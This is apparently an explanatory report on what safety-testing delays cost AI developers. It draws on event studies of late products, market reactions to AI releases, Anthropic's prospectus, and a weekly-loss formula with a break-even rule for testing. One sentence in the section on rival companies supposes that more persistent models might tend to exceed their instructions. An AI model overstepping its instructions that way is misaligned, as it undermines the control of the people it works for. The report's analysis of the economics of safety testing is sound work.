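Google had trouble with another unready product in February 2024. It stopped Gemini from generating images of people after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% on the following Monday, two trading days after the pause. The pause removed one feature of a mostly free product, so lost sales can hardly explain a fall of that size. Google took about six months to bring the feature back, at first only for some paying customers.

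This case also shows how much the measured reaction depends on which days a researcher counts. Chen and colleagues count the day of an announcement and the day before it, so they would have missed Monday's fall. A longer period would have included it, but also the effect of everything else investors heard about Google over the weekend.

### Announced delays in other industries

Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal did the best-known research on late products. In *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (1997), they examined 101 firms that publicly announced they would miss a promised launch date. The announcements lowered a firm's market value by an average of 5.25%, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars. Firms in highly competitive industries lost more, and large, diversified firms lost less.

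Later researchers have found both much larger and much smaller falls. Chen and colleagues collected 324 announcements from the Wall Street Journal. Hendricks and Singhal returned to the subject with a larger sample, and Georgia Tech's *Profits Crash When Firms Delay Product Launches* summarises their study. A conference abstract, *Stock Market Reaction to Preannouncements and New Product Introduction Delays*, covers companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms.

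| Study | Sample | Average effect on market value |
|---|---|---|
| Hendricks and Singhal, 1997 | 101 firms, 1984–1991 | −5.25% |
| Chen and colleagues | 324 announcements, 1989–1997 | −11.40% |
| Hendricks and Singhal's later study, in Georgia Tech's summary | More than 450 firms, 1987–2003 | About −12% |
| *Stock Market Reaction to Preannouncements and New Product Introduction Delays* | 195 delays at S&P 500 companies | −0.98% |

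A few very large falls explain part of the difference. In Chen and colleagues' sample, the median fall was only 4.06%. Drug makers accounted for about 27% of the announcements, and a small drug company may depend on a single product. Centocor, for example, lost 41% of its value in a day in 1992, after American regulators told it they lacked the data to approve its main drug. S&P 500 companies are large and mostly sell many products, so one late product matters less to them.

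Video games may be a closer match for AI models, because studios also sell software that competitors soon overtake. Karasiński (2018), in *Wpływ daty premiery na stopy zwrotu z inwestycji w akcje spółek*, studied 14 game companies listed in Warsaw and found no statistically significant effect on stock returns when a game was postponed. But longer postponements went with larger losses, and with only 14 companies, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

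Investors also seem to react less once they expect a company to be late. *Event studies on the market value effects of new product introduction delays* (Mitchell, 2023) found that the first delay to Boeing's 787 airliner, in 2007, hurt share prices more than a further delay in 2009. A developer that regularly takes time for safety testing might therefore see a smaller reaction than one that does so for the first time.

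*The Effect of Product Introduction Delays on Operating Performance*, a later study by Hendricks and Singhal, suggests that investors have good reason to sell. Over the three years around a delay, firms' return on assets, a measure of profitability, fell by a median of 2.7% to 3.4%. According to the abstract, firms whose shares did worse around the announcement also tended to have worse profits. For products with short lives, Singhal, like Dean Ball, blames the shorter time they have to earn money. However, bad management can make a company both late and unprofitable, so the delay itself probably caused only part of the decline.

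Rivals' shares also fell after a delay, by 0.28% on average in Chen and colleagues' study. Because each late company had many rivals, their combined loss of $179 million exceeded the late company's own loss of $122 million. Investors apparently took one company's delay as a sign of trouble throughout the industry. But rivals sometimes gained. When Advanced Micro Devices delayed its K5 chip in 1995, the shares of its competitor Intel rose by about 3%.

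In AI, one developer's problem could hurt or help its rivals. If OpenAI finds that more persistent models tend to exceed their instructions, investors may suspect that Anthropic's next model will have the same fault. If the fault seems specific to OpenAI, they may expect Anthropic to win customers from it. Chen and colleagues found that rivals did better in fast-growing and competitive industries, which makes a gain for Anthropic more likely.

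### Whether a delay for safety is comparable

Most of the firms in these studies had promised a release date and missed it. AI developers seldom announce release dates far in advance, so investors may never learn that testing delayed a model by a few weeks. They can't react to the delay in that case, although they may notice its effect on sales later.

The delays were also longer than most pre-release testing. Only 73 of the 324 announcements that Chen and colleagues studied gave an expected length, and the median of those was three months. Hendricks and Singhal found some evidence that firms fared better when they estimated how long the delay would last. OpenAI gave such an estimate for GPT-5.6.

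Investors learn from a safety delay that the model has a fault, but also that the company looks for faults and is willing to act on them. Research on product recalls suggests that this willingness can limit a company's losses. Venkatesh Shankar and Yan Liu found that long-term losses from a recall were smaller if the company started it voluntarily and prepared a good remedy, according to Texas A&M University (2017). A recalled product has already reached customers, however, so a recall resembles the suspension of Fable 5 more than the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

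Applying the 5.25% fall to a frontier developer gives an implausible result. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public, so its value would fall by about $79 billion. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's entire revenue over three weeks is about $3.9 billion. A three-week delay would lower its value by 5% only if investors were worried about its position in later years or were overreacting.

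### What model releases do to share prices

Researchers have studied how share prices react to AI releases more than how they react to delays. Developers release models so close together that the effects can be hard to separate. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), an event study of shares and US government bonds, dates both GPT-4 and the first Claude to March 14, 2023. An event study can't separate the effects of two releases on the same day using market-wide prices alone.

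*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* compares companies by how closely their shares follow growth in AI use. Over the five days around a frontier release, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for other common influences on share prices reduced the difference to 0.9% and weakened the statistical evidence for it. Investors therefore seem to learn something valuable from a new model, and a delay would presumably postpone that news. But the comparison covers the stock market in general and doesn't show what the developer itself gained.

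The release that a late developer has most reason to fear is a rival's. Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, examined two Chinese launches. After DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model in January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its value, because investors thought AI companies might need fewer chips. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was close to the best American models, and its price was not far below theirs. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports these changes around its launch:

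| Company | Change in price, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | −17.1% |
| Alphabet | −6.5% |
| OpenAI (pre-IPO futures) | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (pre-IPO futures) | −1.8% |
| Microsoft | −0.5% |

Pre-IPO futures are contracts that let traders bet on a company's value before it sells shares to the public. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, fell furthest. Taboga suggests this is because they sell similar models but lack the established customers, computing capacity and other products that protect large American companies. By this reasoning, if a rival caught up during a delay, it would hurt a small developer with one good model far more than Google.

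Taboga doesn't claim that Kimi K3 caused these falls. Companies were reporting quarterly results at the time, chip shares were already falling, and the conflict between the United States and Iran had flared up again. The futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, possibly in small volumes, so their prices may not reflect what most investors thought.

### A shelved model at a private company

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would be a much better test of how investors react, because OpenAI itself chose to delay the model for safety. OpenAI has no listed shares, so a researcher would have to look at its partners' share prices. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

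Even a serious loss at OpenAI would be hard to see in a partner's shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a partner's stake in OpenAI makes up a tenth of the partner's market value. If the delay lowered OpenAI's value by 5%, the partner's shares would fall by 0.5%, well within an ordinary day's movement. Amazon's gain on its Anthropic stake might offset its loss on OpenAI. The day after the announcement, six technology companies signed the White House accord on AI, which may have affected the same shares.

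News about OpenAI's finances has moved the market more visibly. On October 8, ten days after OpenAI shelved the model, AI shares fell sharply on a report that the company's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was much lower than investors had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Technology shares fell again on December 4, after news about the finances of Nvidia and OpenAI (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*). A study that followed OpenAI's partners for a month after September 28 would include the October fall, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of the delay.

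Private valuations can't show how investors react to a single event. A private company gets a new valuation when it raises money, which may be months after the previous round, and a small group of investors negotiates the price. Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half between its funding round in May 2026 and its stock market listing in November. If the suspension of Fable 5 lowered the valuation by 5% in between, nobody could tell from those two figures.

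Prediction markets give more frequent estimates of a developer's value. Their estimate for Anthropic fell by about 4% on the news of its third-quarter revenue, according to Mowshowitz. They could in principle also show a reaction to a delay, though separating it from the effects of other news would be just as hard.

Anthropic's own shares will eventually be more useful. But the method Chen and colleagues use needs about 200 trading days of prices before an announcement, which Anthropic won't have until about September 2027. Until then, researchers will have to use a shorter history, which gives a less certain estimate of how the shares normally move.

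### Delays that officials control

Investors in June 2026 were more worried about who could impose a delay than about how long it would last. Venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the government's restrictions "hugely bearish" and told Axios that they would create "re-rating pressure". A re-rating here means that investors will pay less for the same profits, for example because they consider those profits less certain.

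A change in what investors expect from officials can matter far more than a single late model. A company with steady profits and a discount rate of 10% is worth ten times its yearly profit. A delay that costs it 2% of one year's profit lowers its value by 0.2%. If investors expect officials to cause the same loss every year, its value falls by 2%, and by more if they also demand a higher return for the uncertainty.

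Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target." Like Ball, he seemed to object more to not knowing the rules than to waiting. Pincus and Kedrosky gave their opinions during a dispute, and neither offered a figure.

Later events offer little clear evidence of the predicted re-rating. Semafor noted that OpenAI was considering a later stock market listing at the time, but its executives reportedly cited SpaceX's volatile first days of trading and an unsettled stock market. Anthropic's valuation still rose, although its fast-growing revenue could have hidden a moderate re-rating. The government also lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 within three weeks, which probably reassured investors.

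### What Anthropic told its future shareholders

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus warned investors about the conflict between speed and safety. The company wrote that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. It also wrote that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks to humanity* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a further warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Investors who take that warning seriously should see some financial value in careful testing, because Anthropic might have to bear much of the cost of a disaster itself.

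Mills reports that Anthropic's warnings to investors run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. Companies must tell investors about their risks, and they have reason to list even remote ones because shareholders may sue over a danger left out. The length is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic considers a disaster, or of how long it would delay a model to avoid one.

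Anthropic's legal structure gives it more freedom to delay a release than most listed companies. It is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. According to the prospectus, a company controlled by its co-founders will also hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders, so ordinary investors who dislike a delay can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders.

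Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to pay less for the shares. If they did, the share price already reflected part of the cost of future delays when trading began. An event study of a later delay would then find only a small fall in the price and understate what Anthropic's caution costs its shareholders.

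Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety, and that Anthropic will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. If investors read the prospectus the same way, the share price includes little allowance for a long delay by Anthropic alone, and such a delay would surprise them.

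## What a week of delay is worth in money

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that delaying their models for safety was expensive, but neither has said how much it cost. Outsiders can now make a rough estimate from Anthropic's published accounts, but it is only illustrative because revenue is the only input they know well.

### A formula for one week

For each week that a finished model waits,

weekly loss = weekly revenue × share that depends on the newest model × margin.

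The share is the revenue the new model would add or protect, as a fraction of what the developer earns now. The margin is what remains of that added or protected revenue after the cost of serving customers, mostly computing power. The formula leaves out salaries and research because the developer pays for those whether or not the model is on sale.

Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives nearly the same figure. The press had reported $16.8 billion before the company published its full results. The quarter had 92 days, so Anthropic averaged about $1.29 billion in revenue a week.

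Now assume that 30% of this depends on the newest model and that the margin is 50%. A week of delay then costs

$1.29 billion × 0.30 × 0.50 ≈ $0.19 billion,

and four weeks cost about $0.77 billion.

### Whether the lost weeks come back

The $0.77 billion is lost permanently only if the earning window ends on a fixed date, as Dean Ball's argument implies. In that case, a week's delay would shorten a 20-week window to 19 weeks.

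If the whole window moves four weeks later, the developer still earns the full 20 weeks' profit of about $3.9 billion. At a discount rate of 15% a year, receiving that money four weeks late costs about 1.15% of it, or $45 million. The same delay costs about 17 times as much if the end date is fixed.

The cost is probably closer to the expensive case if one developer delays alone, and closer to the cheap case if its competitors delay too. If the launch moves back four weeks and the end of the window moves back two, the delay costs about $0.4 billion.

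Falling prices add to the cost of a delay even if the sales window moves with the launch date. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts together took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Without these reductions, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5% higher. If prices keep falling at that rate, they will drop by about 1% in four weeks. Over 20 weeks of sales, that would cost about another $80 million if the model's running costs stay the same. The delay would then cost about $125 million instead of $45 million, still far less than $0.77 billion.

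Anthropic also loses money when customers choose a rival during the wait and stay there. If this takes away 1% of its revenue for a year, the company loses about $0.67 billion in sales and $0.34 billion in profit. The total cost of a four-week delay is then about $1.1 billion if the model's sales window has a fixed end date, or $0.38 billion if the window moves with the release. In the second case, nearly all of the cost comes from customers who don't return.

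The lasting loss could be larger. If rivals took all the revenue that the delayed model would have brought in and kept 40% of it for five months, the developer would lose about 5% of a year's revenue, or $1.7 billion in profit. The 40% is the share of Claude 4 Sonnet's early users who stayed with that model for five months. This scenario is close to a worst case, because most customers would probably keep using the developer's older model during the wait.

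### Which inputs are well known

Each row of this table changes one input and keeps the others the same. The end date is fixed unless otherwise noted.

| Input | Low value | High value | Cost of a four-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly revenue | $0.76 billion (OpenAI, third quarter) | $1.56 billion (Anthropic, October) | $0.46–0.93 billion |
| Share that depends on the newest model | 5% | 50% | $0.13–1.29 billion |
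| Margin | 30% | 85% | $0.46–1.32 billion |
| End of the earning window | Moves with the launch | Fixed | $0.045–0.77 billion |
| Lasting loss of revenue | None | 5% for a year | $0.77–2.45 billion |

Revenue is the most reliable input, but it goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's run-rate revenue had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about $1.56 billion a week, which raises every figure in the estimate by a fifth.

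The evidence on margins is more confusing. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving customers, which implies a margin of about 85%. But the research group Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's margin in late 2025 at about 30%, and Anthropic was projecting about 40% that December.

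Some of the difference comes from ChatGPT's free users, who take up 40 to 50% of the computing power that OpenAI uses to run its models. Without them, OpenAI's margin would have been above 60%.

A company-wide margin may also be too high for this purpose. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that developers' overall margins stayed above 50% through 2025 but their margins on frontier models did not. Cheaper older models and business contracts raised the average. A delay holds back the newest model, which probably has the lowest margin, so 50% seems a reasonable middle value.

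Using Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, 15% in the third quarter, would greatly understate the cost of waiting, because that margin subtracts research and most other expenses that continue during a delay.

Outsiders know least about the 30% share. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models were relatively weak in practice during the third quarter, but its revenue grew by 47%, so much of its business apparently doesn't depend on having the best model at any given time. The 30% figure is probably too high for a routine upgrade like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which mostly took over its predecessor's work, but it might be too low for a model that can do a valuable job no earlier one could.

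Anthropic could estimate the share much better than outsiders can, because it has daily records of what each customer spent before and after every earlier launch.

### How long the earning window lasts

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of models' abilities. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

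If a model earned its best profit margins only while it led the index, and a four-week delay didn't change the date it lost the lead, the delay would eliminate more than half of its time at those margins. But a model in second place still sells, and the lead may be too small for customers to notice. Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0 on the index and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3, with a margin of error of several points for each.

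Free open-weight models may affect prices more. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. So about 17 weeks after a closed model is released, a customer can often get similar quality without paying its developer.

People go on using models for longer than that. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 scientific papers that cited them, counting only papers whose researchers had used the model. Use peaked four years after release for models from 2019, and 18 months after release for models from 2023. Time to peak shrank by about 27% with each release year. If that continued, use of a 2026 model would peak after about seven months, or 30 weeks. This is a long extrapolation. The real peak probably comes sooner, because papers appear months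 after the work they describe. Scientists who still use an old model may be paying very little for it.

The assumed 20 weeks lies between these figures. If the window's end date is fixed, the delay costs $0.77 billion for any window longer than the delay, but the share of the model's profit lost falls from 57% for a seven-week window to 13% for a 30-week one. If the window moves with the launch, the cost rises from about $16 million for a seven-week window to $67 million for a 30-week one.

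### Whether a model must earn back its cost within months

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, examined OpenAI's finances from August 7 to December 11, 2025, when GPT-5 was its flagship model. They estimate that all of OpenAI's products brought in $6 billion and that the computing power to run them cost $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. Spending on staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that profit.

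OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it released GPT-5. Its gross profit while GPT-5 was its flagship model covered about 40% of that amount. Sevilla and colleagues attribute GPT-5's short time as flagship to competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed the original GPT-5 within about three months.

The estimate supports Ball's view that developers have little time to recover their costs, but it doesn't show that they must recover them in that time. OpenAI didn't, and investors, who expected later models to earn more, kept financing it. Some of the research behind GPT-5 was also useful for its successors. The $5 billion figure is rough because Sevilla and colleagues started counting when OpenAI released o3. Including the earlier work on o1 and o3 would make GPT-5 look less profitable. Epoch AI discloses commercial relationships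 with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's gross profit was about $110 million a week. It would still have earned most of that if it had delayed GPT-5, because subscribers would have kept paying for the older models. If 30% of the profit depended on GPT-5, a four-week delay would have cost about $130 million, less than 3% of the research cost.

Anthropic's finances look stronger in 2026. In the first half of the year, it earned about $13.9 billion more than it spent on serving customers. That was enough to cover the $9.7 billion it spent on computing power and infrastructure for research, but not salaries and all its other expenses as well. The high margin helps Anthropic recover its costs sooner, but it also makes each lost week of sales more expensive.

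Anthropic can also afford to wait. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about 190 times the cost of the four-week delay. But it had agreed to pay $69.8 billion for computing and infrastructure over the following 12 months, or about $1.34 billion a week, slightly more than its weekly revenue in the third quarter. A delay doesn't postpone those payments. A small developer with similar obligations and no reserves might have to launch on time to stay in business.

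### Idle servers and full ones

A developer that has reserved servers for a launch can use them for older models or research while it waits. If it has no other use for them, they stand idle, and serving an extra customer would cost almost nothing because the developer has already paid for the computing power. The true margin on lost sales is then close to 100%, which doubles the weekly loss in the example to $0.39 billion.

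Anthropic needed more computing power in the third quarter than it had booked, because demand was higher than it had expected. It normally books 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). The company spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing power that, according to its filing, "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term supply.

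Suppose short-term computing power costs 50% more (an invented figure). The new model in the example would still bring in $387 million a week, but serving its customers would cost $290 million instead of $194 million. The weekly profit would fall from about $194 million to $97 million, halving the cost of a week's delay. If Anthropic could find no extra servers, it would have to sell less of its old models to sell the new one, and would gain only the difference between what the new model earns and what the old ones would have earned.

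### The cost of a day in drug development

Drug companies have estimated the cost of delay for much longer than AI developers have. A patent normally runs from the application date rather than from the drug's launch, so a later launch usually leaves less time to sell the drug under patent. Regulators can extend some patents to make up for part of the lost time.

In 2024, researchers at the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development estimated that a company loses about $500,000 in sales for each day a typical drug is delayed, well below the figures of up to several million dollars that the industry had quoted for years. The example for Anthropic implies lost sales of about $55 million a day, but that is for the newest model of a company with about $67 billion in yearly revenue.

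The drug industry overestimated its losses from delay even though it had decades of sales records and usually knew when its patents would expire. AI developers have only a few years of sales records and no comparable expiry dates, so their estimates of what a week of delay costs could easily be as far off.

### When testing pays for itself

For the developer, a delay is worth its cost when

fall in the probability of a costly failure × cost of that failure > cost of the delay.

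Suppose a serious failure would cost the developer $10 billion in lost customers, compensation and legal expenses. To pay for itself, testing would have to lower the probability of failure by about 8 percentage points if the delay costs $770 million, or by about half a point if it costs $45 million.

The value of testing depends on how much it lowers the probability of a failure, not on how high that probability was to begin with. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a $10 billion failure, and four weeks of testing would let the developer find and fix enough problems to halve that chance. The 5-point reduction is worth $500 million. That is enough to justify the delay if the model's whole sales window moves back with the launch, but not if a rival's release ends the window on a fixed date, so that the delay shortens it.

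The rule also applies to each additional week. With a fixed end date, another week costs $0.19 billion, so it has to lower the probability by about 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. The first weeks of testing will often meet this standard, because testers find the obvious faults then and the testing overlaps with other launch work. Later weeks are harder to justify unless the tests have already found something worrying.

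The size of the failure matters just as much. On the same assumptions, losing a new model for 19 days, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, would cost about $0.5 billion. Avoiding that loss wouldn't by itself justify a four-week delay that costs $0.77 billion, even if testing were certain to prevent it. But investors valued Anthropic at more than $1.4 trillion in its stock market listing, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. A disaster that destroyed a tenth of that value would cost shareholders $140 billion, so reducing its probability by about half a percentage point would justify even the $0.77 billion delay.

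Nobody can measure these probabilities well, because serious failures have been rare and each new model differs from the last. A developer that wants to launch can always choose an estimate low enough to make testing look wasteful. It would be more honest to calculate the break-even point before the tests begin, then ask the testers whether they could plausibly reach it.

### Harm that the developer doesn't pay for

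Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A court might make the developer pay for part of the damage, but the developer can't pay more than it has.

Suppose a failure would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. A developer that counts only its own losses would need testing to lower the probability of failure by about 8 percentage points to justify the delay. If it counted the whole $100 billion, a reduction of less than 1 point would be enough.

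The cost of waiting is also different for society. When a customer buys from Google because Anthropic is late, Google gains the sale that Anthropic loses, which means much of the $0.77 billion only moves between companies. But customers lose four weeks of access to a better model. For a hospital that would have used it to find weaknesses in its software, those weeks could be worth far more than the price of the subscription.
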